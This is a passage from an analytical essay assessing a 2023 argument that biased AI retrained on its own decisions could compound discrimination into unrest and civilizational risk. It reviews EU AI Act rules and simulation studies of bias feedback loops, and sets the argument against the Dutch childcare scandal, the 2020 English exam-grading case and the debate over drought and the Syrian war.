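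| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Replacement of people | Loss of human influence | Increasingly capable | None needed |

Bohdal and his co-authors' focus on AI already in common use is not very original. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen shared that focus, and they pointed to work from 2018 on how narrow AI might be enough to pose an existential risk. Neither version of the 2023 paper cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen.

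The paper is more unusual in starting from unfairness. None of the other accounts in the table makes discrimination the main cause, and none relies on models learning from the consequences of earlier models' decisions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had observed that research on fairness and accountability rarely, if ever, considered existential threats. The retraining loop is the most original part of Bohdal's argument and the part that machine-learning researchers are best able to test.

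### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than any of these accounts. The term covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that could have serious effects on a large scale. Discrimination can qualify, and the digital-rights group CDT points out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names harmful bias and discrimination.

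It is less clear how far companies must consider discrimination. The European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. The third draft had made discrimination a risk that companies could choose whether to consider, and CDT objected. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the final Code must identify potential systemic risks of several types, including risks to fundamental rights and to societal well-being. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so these companies must consider it, though this doesn't make every biased output a systemic risk.

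Bohdal is concerned with exclusion that spreads across institutions and grows over time, whatever kind of model causes it. A bank's small mortgage-scoring model could contribute to that, but the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU AI Act covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring under separate rules for high-risk systems. A general-purpose model's bias could also be a systemic risk in the EU's sense even with no prospect of unrest or collapse.

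The two meanings are closest when lenders, employers and clinics in many countries build on the same general-purpose model and inherit its bias. Under the Code, the model's provider is expected to keep checking that its safeguards work. But the provider may never see the records that would show the bias growing from year to year, which belong to the lenders, employers and clinics.

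## What the evidence says about compounding bias and unrest

Researchers rarely see those records either, so most of what they know about bias over many rounds of retraining comes from simulations. In these, the bias usually grows at first and then levels off or moves unevenly, a weaker pattern than the steady growth in Bohdal and his co-authors' formula. A few real cases have tested the next step in their argument, that unfair automation leads to unrest. In two of the best known, governments backed down before protest turned violent.

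### Why one round of training is not enough

The 2023 paper bases its claim that models amplify bias largely on image experiments by Hall and colleagues. Those experiments also suggest that β, the growth rate in the formula, would differ between models trained on the same data, because very small and very large models amplified the bias more than mid-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small model relies on the easiest clue because it can't learn much else, while a large one learns the real differences and then also uses the easy clue, which increases its confidence. When the group was hard enough to recognize, even fully trained models reduced the bias. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also covers both amplification and reduction.

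Amplification is a realistic worry in lending and hiring, where other details often reveal an applicant's group. But a single round of training can't show how much a gap will grow in later rounds, because the first model looks the same however later models are trained. In the earlier lending example, a 20-point gap grows by 5 percent a round and passes 32 points by the tenth. This assumes that each model learns entirely from its predecessor's decisions. If half the data in every round is fresh and still has the original 20-point gap, the gap settles at about 22 points.

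### Models that learn from earlier models

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) first trained a model on examples labelled by people. In each of many simulated rounds, they then added new examples, some labelled by people and some by the latest model, and trained a new model from scratch on all the data collected so far.

To explain when bias grows, they use the example of photographs of women in a hospital, two thirds of them labeled "nurse", with nothing to show who is a doctor and who is a nurse. A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new woman a nurse. If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 percent. A model that answers "nurse" at random for two thirds of the women gets more pictures wrong but leaves the share at 67 percent. Bias therefore stays stable when a model's outputs resemble samples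 from its training data.

Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a limit. If one round of training adds at most δ to the bias in the data, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, then no later model exceeds the original bias by more than

δ × (m + k) / m

where m is the number of new examples that people label each round and k is the number that the model labels. The reason is that only the model-labelled share of the data passes on the earlier excess, so each round inherits less than the whole of it. When the model labels half the new examples the limit is 2δ, and when it labels 80 percent the limit is 5δ. The formula β^t has no such limit.

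In one experiment, half the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds, the share the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80 percent of new examples, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half.

Bias grew much more in the other image experiment, which used photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which women were over-represented. Women made up 70 percent of the labels in the data, but the first model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97 percent when most labels were model-made and 95 percent when half were. Most of the increase came from training the first model, which left little room for retraining to add more. Labels for activities with a male skew became more male in the same way.

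A feedback loop can also reduce toxicity. Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model complete sentences by searching for the most probable wording. The share of toxic completions fell from 14.5 to 11.5 percent over successive rounds of the loop, because the first model's output was already less toxic than its training data.

The limit depends on a steady supply of labels that no model has influenced, which is harder to get in Bohdal's example of criminal sentencing. If a longer sentence makes someone more likely to reoffend, the record of a new offence is accurate, but the model helped to cause the offence. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the people and things in the pictures stay the same from round to round. Their limit would rise to 20δ if only 5 percent of new records were independent of the model, and there would be no limit if none were.

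### A test on job biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, directly measured an equal-opportunity gap as a small language model was repeatedly trained on its own writing. They first trained the model on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. After each round, they had it choose which of two professions was right for real men and women. The gap score averages squared differences between the sexes, so it isn't in percentage points. A higher score means the model is less fair.

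The researchers varied the starting point for each round of training and the way the model generated biographies. Training either continued from the previous round's model or restarted from the same earlier version. The model either continued a real biography from its opening or wrote a whole one after seeing three real examples.

| Round | Continued, real openings | Continued, whole biographies | Restarted, real openings | Restarted, whole biographies |
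|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

Nearly all of the rise in the first column came in rounds 1 and 4, so the average growth of about 8 percent per round doesn't show steady compounding. In the second column, the gap rose by more than 40 percent and then almost disappeared. This is probably because the model had begun to guess, which treats everyone alike, rather than because it had become fairer. By round 5 its score on a general-knowledge test had dropped from 42 to 25 percent, about what guessing would get.

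The first round is the most useful for anyone monitoring a real system. In the first column, the gap widened noticeably while the general-knowledge score hardly moved, so ordinary quality checks would have missed the change. Proskurina and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently.

### Synthetic data and misleading checks

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained image classifiers for up to 40 generations, each on model-generated images labelled by its predecessor. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent and the classifiers became less fair. On a set of faces, accuracy fell from 57 percent to chance within 10 generations. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline.

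This matters for the recommendation that developers build synthetic datasets for fair training, because such data helps only if someone has checked which groups are missing from it. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) is right that a developer can constrain a generator to make fair data from unfair records. Wyllie and colleagues made the digit classifiers fairer by choosing each training batch to represent groups and outcomes more evenly. The method didn't work for the faces, because the generator produced too few usable pictures of people outside the largest racial group.

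Wyllie and colleagues also tested each classifier against labels from the previous one. The classifiers looked almost perfectly accurate and fair, even though they had drifted far from the original data. A bank auditing its new model against decisions made by its old one could be misled in the same way.

They warn that people might use their work "to fuel despair over the 'long-term' existential harms of models", and ask readers to consider current harms. Bohdal and his co-authors come close to doing what they warn about when they use similar research to argue that unfair AI is a long-term risk to society, but their aim is to get current harms fixed.

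### When a fairer lender does better

Bohdal's loop includes changes to people's lives, which none of these experiments covers. Valdrighi and colleagues modelled such changes for lending, with 500,000 simulated applicants based on US credit data. In one set-up, repaying a loan raises an applicant's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a rejection lowers it by 50. A default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns.

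With those numbers, the lender breaks even on someone with an 83 percent chance of repaying, but a loan raises the applicant's expected score whenever that chance is above 67 percent. Applicants between the two figures would gain from loans that the lender refuses, and many would come back as better customers. The lender would therefore lose little at first by lending to people just below the break-even point, and would profit later.

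Valdrighi and colleagues gave each lending policy a fairness weight from 0, where only the lender's losses count, to 1, where only the worse-off group's rejection rate counts. Any weight below about 0.19 was a mistake, because some fairer policy later left either the lender or the worse-off group better off and the other no worse off. This threshold was 0.09 when repayment raised credit scores by 37.5 points and 0.27 when it raised them by 150. In the 150-point case, the fairer policy lowered the score cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to 550 and left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged.

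The kind of fairness matters, because a lender can also satisfy a rule that equalizes rejection rates by turning away more white applicants. In the 75-point set-up, the lender lost more by doing this than it gained from lending to Black applicants.

Fairness rules can also hurt the group they are meant to help. An applicant with an even chance of repaying loses an average of 37.5 credit-score points by getting the loan. If rejection leaves scores unchanged, a rule that pushes the lender to accept many such applicants makes their group less creditworthy. In an extreme case, where scores could only fall, the lender's accuracy improved as Black applicants became less likely to repay, because more of its later rejections counted as correct, and an auditor who tracked only accuracy would have missed the harm.

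Valdrighi and colleagues follow only one round of decisions and their effects, so they don't show how large the gap is after 20 rounds. They do show that feedback between decisions and people can widen or narrow it.

β is most likely to stay above 1 when a model can recognize the group more easily than the merit, most new records come from models or from lives the models have already altered, and refusals leave people worse qualified. Sentencing may meet all of these conditions. Lending meets fewer, because repayments give the lender some outside evidence, at least about the people it accepts. Even in sentencing the growth can't last, but Bohdal's argument doesn't need it to. A gap that went from 20 points to 40 and stayed there could leave a group with plenty to be angry about.

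### Two scandals and how they ended

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably the closest real case to what Bohdal and his co-authors fear. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select benefit claims for closer checks. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model learned from past cases and treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials made the consequences much worse by demanding that parents repay a whole year's benefit or more, often tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes such as a missing signature. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and later counts were higher. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

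The injustice took years to correct. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the next month and promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full settlement. Two months after the resignation, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed in office.

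In England, the government cancelled the 2020 school exams because of Covid-19, and the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils, and the model then fitted the grades largely to the school's past results. An excellent pupil at a school with poor results could lose out however good the teacher thought they were. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions, which favoured private schools. When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 percent of grades, roughly 280,000, were below the teachers' predictions. Pupils protested in the streets, and on 17 August ministers abandoned the model and let pupils have the teachers' grades where these were higher. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned later that month.

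Both cases support the claim that unfair automation makes people angry, but not the claim that this anger escalates to violence. Correction came faster in England, where pupils all got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and knew whom to blame. Dutch parents got separate letters accusing them of owing money, and many thought they were the only ones. Bias in hiring or credit would look more like the Dutch case, so correction might well be slow.

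Also, these cases became famous because somebody exposed them. Nobody can count the biased systems that never caused a scandal, so two corrections don't show that biased systems normally get corrected.

It may also fail in states with a captive press or courts that obey the government. Good evidence shows that exclusion can lead to war in such places. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, found that ethnic groups shut out of state power were more likely to fight the government. But exclusion from power is a much larger grievance than a gap in loan approvals, and the groups they studied often had leaders and organizations ready to mobilize. Biased AI seems more likely to aggravate an existing exclusion than to create one severe enough to cause war.

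### Drought and the war in Syria

Bohdal and his co-authors use Syria to show how several pressures can combine to produce a long civil war. AI had no part in it, so the example can support only the general idea that stressors add up. They cite *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought*, in which Kelley and colleagues (2015) argued that climate change had made a drought as severe as the one before the 2011 uprising two to three times more likely. In that account, harvests failed, as many as 1.5 million people moved from the countryside to the edges of cities, and the resulting crowding and unemployment added to the unrest.

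In *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*, Selby and colleagues (2017) disputed each step of the argument. They found no clear evidence that human-caused climate change had contributed to the drought. They thought drought migration was far smaller than claimed, perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 families, and attributed part of it to the government's economic reforms, including cuts to fuel and fertilizer subsidies. They also found no good evidence that the migrants had helped start the war. Kelley and colleagues defended their view that drought was a contributing factor, a modest claim that may be true.

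The dispute suggests that the effect of biased AI would be hard to predict. Specialists still can't agree whether this drought helped to cause a war, even though droughts leave visible evidence such as ruined harvests and abandoned farms. The contribution of a biased credit model would be much harder to isolate.

Syria's government also responded very differently from England's. In March 2011, people in Deraa protested after security forces arrested and tortured teenagers over anti-government graffiti. The forces shot at the protesters, and this repression did a lot to turn protest into war. This fits Bohdal's view that protest can become violent when institutions don't yield, but it also means the government's choices mattered at least as much as the original grievance.

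### From civil wars to the end of civilization

The July version covers the last link in one sentence, which states that civil war "could potentially endanger the civilization if present in many countries". It doesn't specify how many countries, or how likely this is. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946. They took place in 36 countries. If unfair AI raised the number of countries by a tenth, about four more would have conflicts. That would be a disaster for the people living there, but civilization would very probably survive it.

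A larger effect would require many countries to break down together for a shared reason. The Dutch and English cases are slight evidence against this, since two rich neighbours with unfair automated systems had separate crises with separate causes. Shared suppliers could change that, as could fragile countries' growing use of AI, although the governments most able to run welfare and credit through AI today tend to have functioning courts and elections.

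Which countries break down may matter more than how many. A civil war in one state with nuclear weapons could endanger the rest of the world more than wars in 20 states without them. Unfair AI would be one of many accumulating pressures on that state's government. Estimating the risk would require knowing how much a given level of exclusion raises the chance of civil war in such a state, how often such a war would lead to nuclear use, and how likely it is that humanity would never recover. Political scientists have some data on the first, but it covers political exclusion, not biased software.
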